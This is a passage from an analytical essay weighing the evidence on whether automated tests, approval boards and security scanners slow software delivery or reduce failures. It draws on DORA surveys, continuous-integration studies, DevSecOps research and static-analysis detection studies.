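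K × D/Q + h × Q/2

where K is the transaction cost of one release and h is the cost of holding one finished change for a month. The cheapest batch size is √(2KD/h).

Automation helps in this model because it lowers K, which makes the best batch size smaller. But an extra check that runs once per release raises K. If it doubled K, the best batch size would grow by about 41%, and the team would release about 29% less often. In the theory behind DORA's early work, a control therefore adds a cost, which fewer failures may or may not offset. Jones points out that the surveys measured neither the two costs nor batch size, though DORA's 2025 survey did cover working in small batches.

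Finster complains that managers mistake results for causes, though he does not dispute DORA's statistics. In *How DevOps teams are using—and abusing—DORA metrics*, he writes that successful organisations concentrated on customers and on better ways of delivering, rather than aiming at the measures, and good numbers followed. He had seen the mistake at his own company. DX's *How to Misuse & Abuse DORA Metrics* recounts that he bought six cases of *Accelerate* for executives there, and that soon some teams were spending two days a month collecting figures, which directors were using to compare teams.

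DORA agrees with Finster that its measures are outcomes. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (2023) found that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance, but DORA warned that speeding up reviews further probably won't help a team whose reviews are already fast and whose delays are elsewhere. Similarly, a control associated with good results across thousands of teams may do nothing for a team whose failures have a different cause.

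Finster is convinced that continuous delivery works, as are many people with long experience of it. *A review of Accelerate*, by a practising software engineer, calls the book's claim of scientific validation questionable but most of its recommendations fine. This seems reasonable, since the advice may be right even though the surveys are too weak to prove it.

### What would settle the question

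A before-and-after study compares each team with itself, so fixed differences between teams don't affect the result. In the example above, it would correctly show that strong teams fell from 10 releases a week to 9 and weak teams from 2 to 1.5.

A before-and-after comparison can still mislead if something else changes at the same time. Suppose a control reduces releases by 10%, but every team gets an AI coding tool that raises its speed by 20% in the month when some of them adopt the control. A strong team that adopts the control would go from 10 releases a week to 10.8, and the control would seem to have helped. Strong teams without it would go from 10 to 12, so the study needs them for comparison. The result can also mislead if a team adds a gate after an unusually bad month, because the next month will probably be better whatever the gate does.

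A phased introduction deals with both problems. A company could introduce a new control to all its teams in random order, a quarter of them each month, and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Because the order is random, strong teams and struggling teams are about equally likely to get the control early. The company loses little by doing this, because many large companies introduce new tools gradually anyway.

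These studies need records from the pipeline as well as surveys. With DORA's answer options, a strong team that slowed from 10 releases a week to 9 would probably tick the same box as before, as would a weak team that slowed from 2 to 1.5, so the survey would miss the slowdown. Forsgren and Kersten recommend system data for this kind of precision and surveys for what the system doesn't record, such as work that bypasses version control. If a gate's log shows a six-minute delay but developers report half an hour, the log may omit the time changes spend in a queue.

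A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. A company could give the control to a random half of its teams. It could also randomise individual changes, so that the check holds up half of them and runs in the background for the rest. This second design would measure the delay well, but it might underestimate the benefit, because developers who learn from the check will also write better code in the changes it doesn't hold up.

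Trials of this kind are feasible for common failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in fail rate from 6% to 4%, a company would need about 1,900 releases with the control and as many without. Twenty strong teams on each side would produce that many in about ten weeks, though the trial would have to be larger if failures cluster in particular teams. Serious incidents are much harder to study. If each team without the control suffers one extra serious incident every 200 months, the chance that any of the 20 teams will have such an incident during the trial is only about one in five.

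## Automated tests and manual approval: effects on speed and defects

In *Accelerate*, Forsgren and colleagues found that teams that needed approval from outside the team, such as from a manager or a change advisory board (a committee that decides which changes may go live), released less often and took longer to get changes to users and to restore service. Outside approval was not correlated with change fail rate. The book concludes that outside approval slows teams down without making their systems more stable, and that it is worse than having no approval process.

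The researchers compared ways of approving changes: approval by an outside body, approval for high-risk changes only, review by colleagues, and no approval. They did not compare teams that have automated checks with teams that have none, though people often cite this finding in favour of automated checks. They mention the pipeline only in their advice to combine peer review with automation that rejects bad changes. Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014) also compares approval boards with "peer-based code review techniques".

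The effect of approval on delivery performance also seems to depend on how many changes need it. According to a line from the book included in *Book thoughts and notes accelerate*, requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with delivery performance.

The finding about boards goes back to Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, which used more than 9,200 responses to a December 2013 survey. It found that outside approval greatly reduced throughput and had a negligible effect on failed changes. But it also found that change fail rate did not correlate with any specific practice examined, including automated testing. The lack of correlation therefore counts against tests as much as against boards. The survey may have measured failures too roughly to detect either effect.

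Automated testing was associated with shorter lead times in 2014. According to the report, this is because good tests spare a team long rounds of manual testing. Here too, the alternative to the automated control was a slow manual one.

In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. If 10% of teams without such approval were low performers, 26% of teams with it would be. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers, so some of the poorer performance may come from confusion about the procedure rather than from the approval itself.

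DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate. It also tested whether approval might make things worse by slowing releases, so that changes pile up into larger batches, which fail more often. The data supported this explanation. But *Accelerate* reports no overall correlation between approval boards and failure. If boards cause extra failures through larger batches, something must be offsetting that harm, possibly that the boards also catch some faults.

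### Risky systems attract approval

An organisation is more likely to set up an approval board for a system that has already caused trouble. DORA acknowledges that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals, although it believes this makes the problems worse. Regulators also demand more formal control in banking and healthcare, where failures can be very harmful.

A survey could miss a real benefit of approval boards if risky systems are more likely to have them. Suppose boards prevent 30% of failures, cutting the change fail rate from 20% to 14% for risky systems and from 10% to 7% for ordinary ones. If there are equally many systems of each kind, and 80% of the risky ones but only 20% of the ordinary ones have a board, the average fail rate is 12.6% with a board and 12% without. A survey comparing these averages would find no benefit from the boards.

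The finding about speed is harder to explain away, because waiting for next week's meeting delays a change. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes Gus Paul of Morgan Stanley, who describes an engineer there documenting everything needed to release a single line of code, including 81 steps of paperwork.

The same article describes an analysis by the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, of more than a million changes to live systems. Frequent releases and automated infrastructure were among the factors associated with successful changes. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes during 2019. The regulator questioned whether boards provide much assurance. Mike Long, who co-wrote the article, founded Kosli, which sells change-tracking software, so he has an interest in replacing manual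 approval.

A control can be useful even if it approves most changes. Developers may fix or withdraw doubtful changes before the approval meeting, and a test suite can be worth keeping even when 90% of changes pass it. Better measures of a control's value are how many approved changes later failed and how many rejected ones would have. A board that rejects nothing for a year can help only by making developers more careful or by coordinating their work. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* includes coordination among the jobs that boards should keep.

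The effects of automation are also hard to separate from those of other good practices. In Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, firms that gave employees a large say in how they manage changes were more than five times as likely to manage changes very effectively. The firms that focused most on automation also involved their employees the most, so either automation or employee involvement could explain the better results.

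The surveys give a team with a slow approval board good reason to try peer review and automated checks instead. This approach still takes people's time, since a colleague has to read each change, and DORA also advises extra scrutiny for high-risk changes.

### What happens when projects adopt continuous integration

Project records allow a more direct comparison between using automated checks and not using them. Researchers can compare open-source projects that use continuous integration with projects that don't, or compare the same project before and after it adopted the practice. Soares, Sizilio and colleagues (2021) reviewed 101 such studies and related surveys, published between 2003 and 2019, in *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development*.

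In 38 of the papers, the reviewers found 125 claims about the effects of continuous integration. Most were favourable, but only five of the 38 papers used a control or comparison group, and nearly half of the claims came from surveys. The reviewers also warn that researchers are more likely to publish positive results.

Of the 101 studies, 43 also gave no criterion for deciding whether a project used continuous integration. The most common criterion in the others was that the project had signed up for a service such as Travis CI, which builds and tests each change automatically. But developers can sign up and then write few tests or ignore the results, while a project without such a service may have plenty of tests that developers run on their own computers. The studies therefore often compare two ways of running tests, and only partly compare having tests with having none.

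In *Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (2015), Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues narrowed 918 projects that had used Travis CI to the 246 that used it actively, because the others had tried it for only a few months. They found that teams with continuous integration could merge more contributions from outsiders, with no observable loss of code quality. This supports DORA's claim that speed and stability can go together. It is weaker evidence that the tests improved quality, since the study found only that quality did not observably fall.

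Hilton and colleagues (2016) found that projects with continuous integration released more often than projects without it, and more often than they had before adopting it. The evidence on how long proposed changes take to merge is mixed. Soares and colleagues compare four studies of this, including Hilton's 2016 study and a 2018 study by Bernardo and colleagues.

| Year | Sample | Comparison | Time to merge with continuous integration |
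|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 103,284 merge requests in 40 projects | Regression across merge requests | Shorter |
| 2016 | 653,404 merge requests | Merge requests with and without build results | Shorter |
| 2017 | 77 projects | The same projects before and after adoption, allowing for existing trends | No apparent effect |
| 2018 | 87 projects | The same projects before and after adoption | Slightly longer |

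The 2017 and 2018 studies compare each project with itself, which makes them more reliable, and neither found that merging became faster. In the 2017 study, *The impact of continuous integration on other software development practices*, Zhao and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, estimating the trend before projects adopted continuous integration and then looking for a jump or a change of slope at adoption. Merging was already slowing as the projects matured, and it kept slowing at about the same rate afterward. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made continuous integration look like the cause of that slowdown.

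Bernardo and colleagues studied whether merged changes reached users sooner after adoption, and concluded that projects should not count on it. Merge requests had a longer lifetime after adoption in 47 of the 87 projects (54%). That is close to an even split: a fair coin tossed 87 times would come up heads at least 47 times in about a quarter of trials. The overall slowdown was small but statistically significant.

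A slowdown of this kind could come from a rise in submissions rather than from the tests. Bernardo and colleagues also found that projects received more merge requests after adopting continuous integration. If reviewers can handle 20 a week and submissions rise from 18 to 25, a queue forms even if the tests take no time. The project merges more changes than before, but each one waits longer. DORA's throughput factor includes both the number of releases and the lead time, and in this case the number of releases could improve while the lead time gets worse.

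### Why more bug reports can be good news

Most studies of project records judge quality by counting bug reports, but a rise in reports can mean either that the software has more faults or that people are finding more of the faults it has. Suppose a program has 100 faults and people report 30 of them. The team then adopts automated tests, which help it write better code and also expose hidden faults. If the program now has 80 faults and people report 45, reports have risen by half while the number of faults has fallen by a fifth.

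Vasilescu and colleagues found that core developers, who do most of the work on a project, discovered significantly more bugs in teams that used continuous integration. The increase is probably a sign that the checks were working. A developer's bug report before release suggests that they are, while a user's report after release suggests that a fault got past them.

The 2021 reviewers disagreed about how to classify this result. One recorded it as evidence that continuous integration reduces defects, and another as evidence that teams deal with defects faster. A third reviewer chose defect reduction, although the original claim was about finding more bugs. So at least one of the review's six claims of defect reduction, which come from five papers, doesn't show that the software had fewer faults.

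The findings on repairs are also mixed. Rahman and colleagues (2018) found that open-source projects resolved more of their bugs after adopting continuous integration, while Zhao and colleagues found that projects resolved issues more slowly. Both results may be right, because issues include feature requests as well as bugs.

In *Continuous Integration and Software Quality*, Soares, da Costa and Kulesza (2023) tried to identify causation rather than just correlation. They used earlier research to draw a causal diagram of the kind DORA uses, linking continuous integration, bug reports, project age, the amount of testing and other factors. They then gathered a year of records from 148 open-source projects, half of which used Travis CI. They required evidence of real builds and tests to exclude projects that had set up the service without really using it. The projects had 3,199 bug reports in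 total.

The researchers tested ten of the original diagram's predictions about which factors should be unrelated. Five failed, so they added or reversed arrows until the remaining predictions matched the data. They concluded that continuous integration has a beneficial causal effect on bug reports, both directly and through better communication and more frequent commits.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the study's method makes it seem. The number of bug reports did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.13), and the researchers give no estimate of how many bugs continuous integration prevents. They based the arrow from continuous integration to bug reports in their diagram on earlier research and never tested whether the diagram would fit the data without it. Their tests could reveal missing arrows between other factors, but a diagram can pass all of them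 even if this arrow is wrong.

The researchers also use a single arrow for two findings they cite from earlier research, that teams with continuous integration discover more bugs and that their projects have fewer defects. The diagram therefore doesn't separate better detection from better code.

They are also inconsistent about commit frequency. They write in one passage that frequent commits influence whether a project uses continuous integration, and in another that continuous integration leads to frequent commits. If the second claim is right, adjusting for commit frequency hides part of the benefit of continuous integration.

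Continuous integration may have helped even though the difference in bug reports wasn't significant. The projects that used it were more popular and received more merge requests, and busy projects tend to attract more bug reports. Without it, they might have had more reports than quieter projects. An estimate that adjusted for activity would be more informative than the raw comparison.

### What the studies can say about cost

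This research shows that automated tests have a marginal cost. Soares and colleagues found repeated reports that continuous integration adds complexity and technical difficulties, including unreliable tests. In one survey, 31 respondents said they struggled to configure the build environment. In another, of 68 developers at three large companies, teams that did more continuous integration and testing rated their own productivity lower. That survey had no outside measure of productivity, so the teams may have been more productive than they felt. Even so, somebody has to write the tests and set up the service, so the marginal cost isn't zero.

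The studies of merging times record the total time from proposing a change to merging it, including the wait for a reviewer, so they can't isolate the delay caused by automated tests. If the tests add ten minutes but save the reviewer ten minutes of checking by hand, the total stays the same. The total can also rise when the tests take no longer than before, for example if many new contributors make everyone wait longer.

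Automated tests could well save more time than they take. Eleven of the studies in the 2021 review reported higher productivity or efficiency, for reasons such as less debugging and less repetitive manual work. Developers can also trace a fault more easily if they hear about it minutes after making a change rather than months later. But the studies measured productivity in different ways, including developers' opinions, time saved and the number of outside contributions accepted. They also don't compare the savings with the hours teams spend on the tests, so they don't show whether the tests save at least as much time as they take.

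Studies of faster releases, such as the one by Khomh and colleagues (2012) on Firefox, can't isolate the effect of an automated check on speed or defects. A project that releases more often usually also changes the size of its releases and the time available for testing.

Whether automated tests save a team time depends largely on what they replace. Suppose a team spends 40 hours a month testing by hand, and an automated suite that does the same job takes 10 hours a month to maintain. Switching saves the team 30 hours a month, even if the suite never catches a fault that the manual testers would have missed. A team that already tests automatically and adds another suite with the same upkeep spends 10 more hours a month, which it has to recover through the extra faults the new suite catches.

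## What happened to delivery as security checks were added

Automated tests usually replace work that people already did by hand. Security checks are more often new work, or work that specialists used to do after the developers had finished. DevSecOps is the practice of building security work and its automated checks into everyday development and operations. Adopting it takes time, because a firm has to choose tools, connect them to the pipeline, agree on which findings should block a release, and get two departments to work together. Delivery may get worse in the meantime, even if it recovers later.

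### Half as much time on security fixes

In their 2016 report, Puppet and DORA wrote that high performers spent 50% less time fixing security issues than low performers. They attributed the difference to high performers building security into daily work while others added it at the end, when design flaws are expensive to fix.

The figure covers only the time respondents said they spent on repairs, not the number of flaws in their software or whether anyone broke in. A team can spend less time on repairs because its code is safer or because it overlooks more flaws.

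Puppet and DORA also grouped teams by delivery performance, not security practices, so part of the saving might come from having a fast pipeline, regardless of its security checks.

The 2016 report recommends a security review of every major feature "while ensuring that the security review process does not slow down development". This recommendation isn't evidence that such reviews cause no delay.

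### Five levels of involvement

A later survey, Puppet, CircleCI and Splunk's *2019 State of DevOps Report*, looked more closely at adoption. It is separate from DORA's report of the same year, and 2,949 people answered it online in May and June 2019. The researchers divided software delivery into five phases (requirements, design, building, testing and deployment) and asked which ones typically involved security teams or experts. They gave each firm a level based on the number of phases.

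| Level | Phases that involve security | Can release on demand | Do release on demand | Call security a major constraint on fast delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 49% | 26% | 31% |
| 2 | One | 44% | 23% | 42% |
| 3 | Two | 36% | 19% | 48% |
| 4 | Three or four | 48% | 22% | 43% |
| 5 | All five | 61% | 34% | 33% |

About 16% of firms were at level 1. At three quarters of these, security staff became involved only when someone reported a problem in the live system or an audit was due. Most firms began by involving security in testing, then added deployment, and then building. But the order varied, and respondents at level 3 reported nine of the ten possible pairs of phases.

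The levels count the phases that involve security specialists, not the automated checks in the pipeline. A firm where a specialist reads every change by hand could be at level 5, while a firm whose developers run several scanners without any specialist might be at level 1. The researchers say that the more advanced firms also had a lot of automation, so specialist involvement and automation probably go together, but the table can't show how much delay an automated check adds.

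### The dip at level 3

The share of firms able to release on demand falls from 49% at level 1 to 36% at level 3, then rises to 61% at level 5. The researchers believe manual approvals cause the dip. Firms at level 3 have moved approvals from after a release to before it but have not yet automated them. If they are right, the delay comes from manual work rather than automated controls, and automating the approvals would fix it. The researchers do not test this explanation.

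The size of the dip depends on which answers are counted. Respondents could also say that they were able to release "2 times a day or more". If the report's chart runs from the fastest answer to the slowest, as it appears to, 31% of firms at level 3 gave this answer, compared with 11% at level 1. The two fastest answers together make up 60%, 59%, 67%, 68% and 74% for the five levels, with no dip at level 3. Many level 3 firms could evidently release often but not whenever they liked. That would fit the explanation about approvals, since a firm might release every morning and afternoon but need a signature each time. The slowdown would also be milder than the headline figures suggest.

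However, almost half of the respondents at level 3, the middle level, called security a major constraint on delivering software quickly. Among respondents with security jobs, the share who reported a lot of friction with delivery teams rose from 38% at level 1 to 70% at level 3, then fell to 25% at level 5. Only about 9% of all respondents worked on information or application security teams, so there may have been only about 50 of them at each level. Among everyone else, the share reporting a lot of friction rose from 31% to 43%, then fell to 29%.

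The researchers call this pattern a J curve, in which things get worse before they get better, and they encourage firms in the middle to keep going. But they surveyed different firms at each level and did not follow any firm from one level to the next, so the same percentages could arise even if security had no effect on any firm's speed.

Suppose 65% of firms with modern systems can release on demand, and 25% of firms with old systems, whatever they do about security. Suppose also that modern firms make up 60% of level 1, 27.5% of level 3 and 90% of level 5. The shares able to release on demand would then be:

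- level 1: 0.60 × 65% + 0.40 × 25% = 49%
- level 3: 0.275 × 65% + 0.725 × 25% = 36%
- level 5: 0.90 × 65% + 0.10 × 25% = 61%

These figures match the survey's exactly, although no firm in the example has changed speed. The mixture is invented, but a similar one could easily occur. Level 1 might contain many young firms with modern systems and no security department, while level 3 might contain many banks with old systems and regulators who insist on security reviews.

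Level 5 probably contains more firms that were already good at delivery. The researchers found that 22% of firms at level 5 had reached an advanced stage of DevOps, compared with 6% at level 1. They conclude that good DevOps practices make good security possible. On that reading, the firms at level 5 can add security everywhere because they already release easily, and the 61% is not evidence that security made them faster. The researchers also write that full integration "does not necessarily make delivery quicker", but doesn't slow it down significantly.

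If the J curve does describe what happens to a single firm, the firm loses releases during the slow period and may take years to make them up. A team that releases ten times a week might drop to seven for a year while it adds security checks, then settle at 11. It would make about 150 fewer releases in the first year and about 50 more in each later year, so it would need three more years to catch up. If it settled at ten, it would never catch up, although a survey taken after the first year would show no slowdown.

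### Small gains in repair time, large gains in confidence

Puppet, CircleCI and Splunk were surprised to find that firms at higher levels did not repair critical vulnerabilities dramatically faster. At level 5, 11% of respondents could make such a repair in less than an hour, compared with 7% at level 1 and 6% at levels 2, 3 and 4. The gap was wider for repairs within a day, which half of the respondents at level 5 could make, compared with 38% at level 1 and about a third at levels 2 and 3.

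The researchers suspect that handovers between departments take up most of the time needed to fix vulnerabilities. A security team typically scans for vulnerable machines using an outdated list, often in a spreadsheet, then asks the operations team for a current one and scans again. It passes the results to another team, which decides what to fix, finds the machines, and tests and installs the repairs. A faster scanner would shorten only part of the process.

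The survey's largest improvement is in confidence. At level 1, 38% of respondents felt that their firm's security policies and processes significantly improved its security, compared with 82% at level 5. The researchers used this question because they couldn't test how secure the firms were. But a firm that involves specialists in all five phases presumably believes in the approach, so its employees could be confident whether or not it works. Respondents at level 1 also had fewer security processes to feel confident about.

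Audit results are inconclusive because, as with bug reports, a rise in findings may come from a better search. At level 1, 27% of respondents said that audits always or often found issues that needed immediate correction. This rose to 47% at level 3 and fell to 29% at level 5. The researchers think that firms at level 1 have plenty of problems but don't look very hard for them, and that their audits are less frequent and less demanding.

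The researchers also ranked 16 practices by their effect on security, using Shapley regression, which estimates how much each of several overlapping practices contributes to a prediction. They had no direct measure of security, so the ranking is best read as showing which practices were associated with respondents' belief that their firm's security was better.

Threat modelling ranked first. In this exercise, developers and security staff work out together what an attacker would want and how the attacker might get it. Building security tools into the pipeline ranked second, but two common examples of such tools, dependency checkers and static analysis, ranked 14th and 15th. The researchers explain that practices confined to one team matter less than those that require teams to work together. Having a scanner may also do little unless its results reach developers during their normal work.

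The ranking is weak evidence, though. It lists treating security requirements as design constraints twice, ninth and last, so at least one of those positions must be wrong. A practice can also have more effect than people perceive, since a dependency checker that quietly blocks a dangerous library may attract less notice than a meeting.

### Security practices and continuous integration

DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* covered a different kind of security work, supply-chain security, which protects software from tampering on its way from the source code to the user. The subject became urgent after the SolarWinds attack, in which attackers got into companies and government networks through a software update. About 1,350 people answered questions that included how firmly their teams had established 13 protective practices, such as building every release on a central system rather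 than a developer's own computer, having two people approve each change, and signing a record of how the software was built.

These practices predicted better software delivery, but only in teams that also had continuous integration. A simple model of such a relationship is

delivery = a + b × security + c × integration + d × security × integration

In this model, one more unit of security practice changes delivery by b + d × integration. DORA's finding means that b is near zero and d is above zero, so security practices improve delivery a good deal for teams with a lot of continuous integration and do nothing for teams without it. DORA goes further in its summary, writing that without continuous integration, delivery and security controls "might be in conflict". A conflict would require a negative b, but the detailed results show no effect.

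It makes sense that security practices are easier to add to a good pipeline. If a central server already builds every change, a team can add a signature or a scan there once for all of them. A team whose developers build releases on their own machines has to change how everyone works. The work needed to add a security control may therefore depend largely on what the team has already built, and the total includes that earlier work.

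The result may also arise because the security score partly measures whether a team has a good pipeline, which DORA has long associated with good delivery. The first of the 13 practices is using a central continuous integration system, and several others describe well-organised builds. DORA was surprised that the security practices seemed to account for much of the benefit of continuous integration, and wondered whether its measure reflected the team's general performance.

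DORA's results that year were unusual in other ways. Good documentation was associated with worse delivery, contrary to earlier surveys, and so was frequently merging work into one shared version of the code. The share of respondents with five years' experience or less also rose, from 14% in 2021 to 35%. DORA tests more than a hundred relationships in each report and warns that some will appear by chance. It planned to recheck the security finding the following year.

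In the same survey, 56% of respondents agreed that their company's security processes slowed down development of the applications they worked on. DORA was encouraged that fewer people agreed with this than with its other statements about security, but acknowledged that a majority had agreed. The true figure may be lower, because DORA had noticed in early tests that people tended to agree with some of its security questions. The statement also covers manual reviews, not just automated checks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that security controls usually don't slow development. It doesn't contradict the finding that teams with good security practices deliver better, since those teams may have other advantages.

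### What practitioners complain about

Academic studies of DevSecOps report the conflict between speed and security more directly. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (Rajapakse, Zahedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies published between 2011 and mid-2020 and identified 21 kinds of difficulty. One is that rapid releases leave too little time for thorough security testing, so developers have to trade release speed against thoroughness. Some organisations were reluctant to adopt DevSecOps because they thought speed and security were incompatible.

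The most common complaints were about tools. Static analysis could take a long time to scan a whole program, and developers then had to sort the real flaws from many false alarms. In one of the studies, adding a scanner greatly increased the time it took to build and test each change. A firm that releases once a quarter may hardly notice a two-hour scan, but a team that releases five times a day would need ten hours of scanning a day if it ran a full scan for each release. The same check therefore becomes more of a burden as a team releases more often, unless the team scans only what has changed or lets releases go ahead while the scan runs.

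The reviewers list threat modelling, risk analysis and much regulatory compliance work as difficult to automate. Penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, also needs people to set up the tools and interpret the results. Threat modelling ranked highest in the 2019 survey, so the practice that respondents seemed to value most is among the hardest to automate.

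The review also reports that developers felt security staff judged their work and took away their autonomy. One developer said that nobody wanted responsibility for security "because it adds nothing". These accounts help explain the friction at the middle levels of the 2019 survey, where the two departments had begun to work together but were not yet used to it.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Practitioners' Perspectives on Security Tool Integration into DevOps* (2021), Rajapakse, Zahedi and Babar analysed 31 webinars from 2017 to 2020 and found similar complaints. One speaker said that a scan that takes hours is too slow for a pipeline that builds and releases software in minutes. Another said that false alarms cause distrust, because security staff want developers to deal with most of the findings while engineers want to release. Speakers also complained that people had to adjust the tools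 by hand and write new rules when new threats appeared.

Some of the speakers worked for companies that sell DevOps products, which gave them a reason to call existing scanners outdated. The review set out to collect difficulties, so it shows that the conflicts occur, but not how common they are or whether the checks were worth the trouble. Some of the complaints may also be out of date, because newer tools can be faster. Fitting scanners into developers' work is still a problem, though. *Automating Static Code Analysis Through CI/CD Pipeline Integration* (Wadhams, 2026) describes a way to send a scanner's findings automatically to the system where developers already keep their tasks. The paper reports a positive effect on security awareness, but also a possible learning curve and a trade-off between secure coding and disruption to the team's work.

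Many firms may not have adopted DevSecOps fully enough to experience all of these drawbacks. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of research, describes awareness of DevSecOps as high, but says that few teams combine several kinds of security check in one pipeline and few adjust their security tests in response to what the pipeline finds.

### One team that added a scanner

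Studies that follow a team through a change are harder to find than surveys. Even for AI coding tools, *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* identifies only one published quasi-experiment (a comparison without random assignment) that reports all four of DORA's older measures. That study covered 42 changes by one team.

*Integrating DAST in Kanban and CI/CD* (Thool and Brown, 2025) describes one team's case in detail. DAST stands for dynamic application security testing, in which a tool attacks a running program from outside, as an intruder would. Thool spent three months in a team of 23 that managed an organisation's logins and digital identities. The team had no automated security tests and wanted to add some to its pipeline.

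The first scanner, which was free, worked on simple web pages but didn't work well on the team's more complex applications. An engineer had already written a program to log the scanner in and start the scans. The team then moved to a commercial product, whose support staff helped with the setup. The team soon found it didn't have time to deal with every alert, so it decided to address only those of medium or high severity. It also decided to run the scans once a quarter to limit the effect on its development schedule.

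Afterwards, eight of the ten members who agreed to an interview said the scans had little or no effect on the team's speed. One manager estimated the time needed at 10 to 15 minutes a quarter. Even if all 23 members spent that long, the total would be about four to six hours a quarter.

This control looks as though it took almost no effort because one engineer had done nearly all the work. The lead developer put that engineer's share at 99.99% and expected difficulties once the engineer left. The organisation's effort included months of setup that the other members hardly noticed. Thool had also led the project as a member of the team, so the interviewees were discussing a colleague's work and may have been polite about it.

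The scans did not delay any releases either. A tester told Thool and Brown that the scans were still not automated in the pipeline, and a vulnerability introduced just after one scan could remain for three months before the next. Team members disagreed about what the scans had found. The lead developer said there were no vulnerabilities to fix, while an analyst said the scans had identified some the team might otherwise have missed.

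Several team members wanted to scan more often, and one suggested a scan with every release. The lead developer's "ultimate goal" was for the pipeline to reject any release with a vulnerability. The team would then have to wait for each scan and deal with its false alarms before releasing anything.

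## Does automated scanning reduce security incidents?

Even a gate as strict as the one Thool and Brown's lead developer wanted can prevent an incident only if several conditions hold. The code must contain a flaw, the scanner must detect it, and someone must fix it in time. It must also be a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have exploited, and the attack must be one that would have done harm. If these conditions are independent of one another, the expected number of incidents prevented is

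flaws × share detected × share of those fixed × share attackers would exploit × share of those that would do harm

When the shares are multiplied together, the result is small if any one of them is small. Researchers have studied detection and repair in some detail, and security firms count the published vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, but harm is much harder to measure.

### How scanners work and what they can't see

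Static analysis tools look for patterns defined by rules. The simplest, such as Flawfinder, search a program's text for functions that programmers often misuse. More complex ones, such as CodeQL, build a model of the program and follow data through it, for example from the online shop's search box to a database command.

Scanning tools can't find a flaw that no rule describes. Suppose the shop shows order 1001 to anyone who types that number into the web address, even if someone else placed the order. The code is missing a check on who is asking, but each line looks normal, and a general rule can't specify who should be allowed to see the order. Tools can also lose track of data that passes between programs. A speaker in one of the webinars that Rajapakse and colleagues analysed knew of no static analysis tool that could follow data across many small services.

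Dependabot, a free dependency scanner built into the code-hosting site GitHub, reads the files in which a project lists its libraries and their exact versions. It also finds the libraries that those libraries use, and compares every version with GitHub's database of known vulnerabilities. When it finds a match, it opens a pull request that updates the library to the lowest safe version. It misses vulnerabilities that nobody has reported and library code that a developer has pasted into the project without listing it. It can also flag a vulnerability in a part of a library that the program never uses.

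Secret detectors search for text in a known format, such as a cloud provider's access keys, and for long strings that look random. They can easily miss a password made of ordinary words, and they don't detect a key that someone sends in a chat message. Deleting a leaked key from the code doesn't stop it from working, so someone also has to cancel it.

Many projects don't run these tools at all. *Enterprise-Driven Open Source Software* (Angermeir, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2021) studied 8,423 open-source projects whose main contributors were company employees. Using data collected in August 2020, the researchers found security tools in the pipelines of only 575 projects, or 6.8%. *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Bennett, Hall and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,003 developers. Of these, 204 used static analysis for security, and 54% of those 204 had not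 configured their tools.

### How many flaws scanners find

In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel ran three popular static checkers on 594 real bugs from 15 Java projects. The checkers produced 5,247 warnings, and the researchers kept only those that were on lines developers had changed to fix the bug or that disappeared after the fix. They then inspected the remaining 153 by hand and concluded that the three checkers together had found 27 of the bugs, or 4.5%.

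The inspection mattered because a warning can appear on a faulty line without describing the fault. In one case, a piece of code ignored the time zone it received, and a checker warned about that error. In another, the code mishandled some numbers, but the warning on the same line was about a missing label. An earlier study counted any warning on a faulty line as a success and reported that tools found 50% to 95% of bugs, but one of those tools flagged up to 57% of all lines.

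Habib and Pradel also examined 20 of the missed bugs. Fourteen were errors specific to the application, such as a forgotten special case, and matched none of the patterns the checkers supported.

The 4.5% figure covers bugs of all kinds, so it is not an estimate for security scanners. It may also understate what the checkers can catch, because bugs that developers find with a checker and fix before submitting their code never enter a collection like this one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that results in this field depend on the collection of bugs and the method, and that some results conflict. For example, *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) reports that SpotBugs, one of the checkers Habib and Pradel used, flagged the faulty line for about 12% of very small bugs. With all its warnings switched on, it also reported more than 200 million other possible bugs.

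Scanners do better on known vulnerabilities in C. Lipp and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, tested six tools on 192 vulnerabilities in 27 projects. Individual tools missed 47% to 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combinations missed 30% to 69%, but flagged more of the code.

In *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) ran five free tools on individual code changes, as a pipeline would. The 815 changes had contributed to 319 vulnerabilities in 92 C and C++ projects. The best tool, Flawfinder, put a warning in at least one vulnerable function (a named block of code) in 52% of the changes. Of the 697 changes where the researchers could identify the vulnerable functions, the five tools together warned about 541 (78%) and missed the other 156.

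These percentages count any warning in a vulnerable function, even one about a different problem. If the warning must also name the right type of vulnerability, Flawfinder's share drops from 52% to 38% and CodeQL's from 46% to 11%. At least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability. An unrelated warning can still help by drawing a reviewer's attention to the vulnerable code. Reviewers who had time to read a quarter of the changed code would find up to about 6% more of the vulnerable functions if they started with the functions that had warnings. With the best tool for the purpose, they would also read about 13% less code before reaching the first vulnerable function. The researchers call both improvements substantial.

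CodeQL missed some flaws because its rules are narrow. For example, it didn't catch a program mishandling the certificates that secure web connections, because the program used Windows functions and some of CodeQL's rules covered only a different library. Of 38 changes that contributed to access-control flaws, like the one that exposes order 1001, only one received a warning of the right type.

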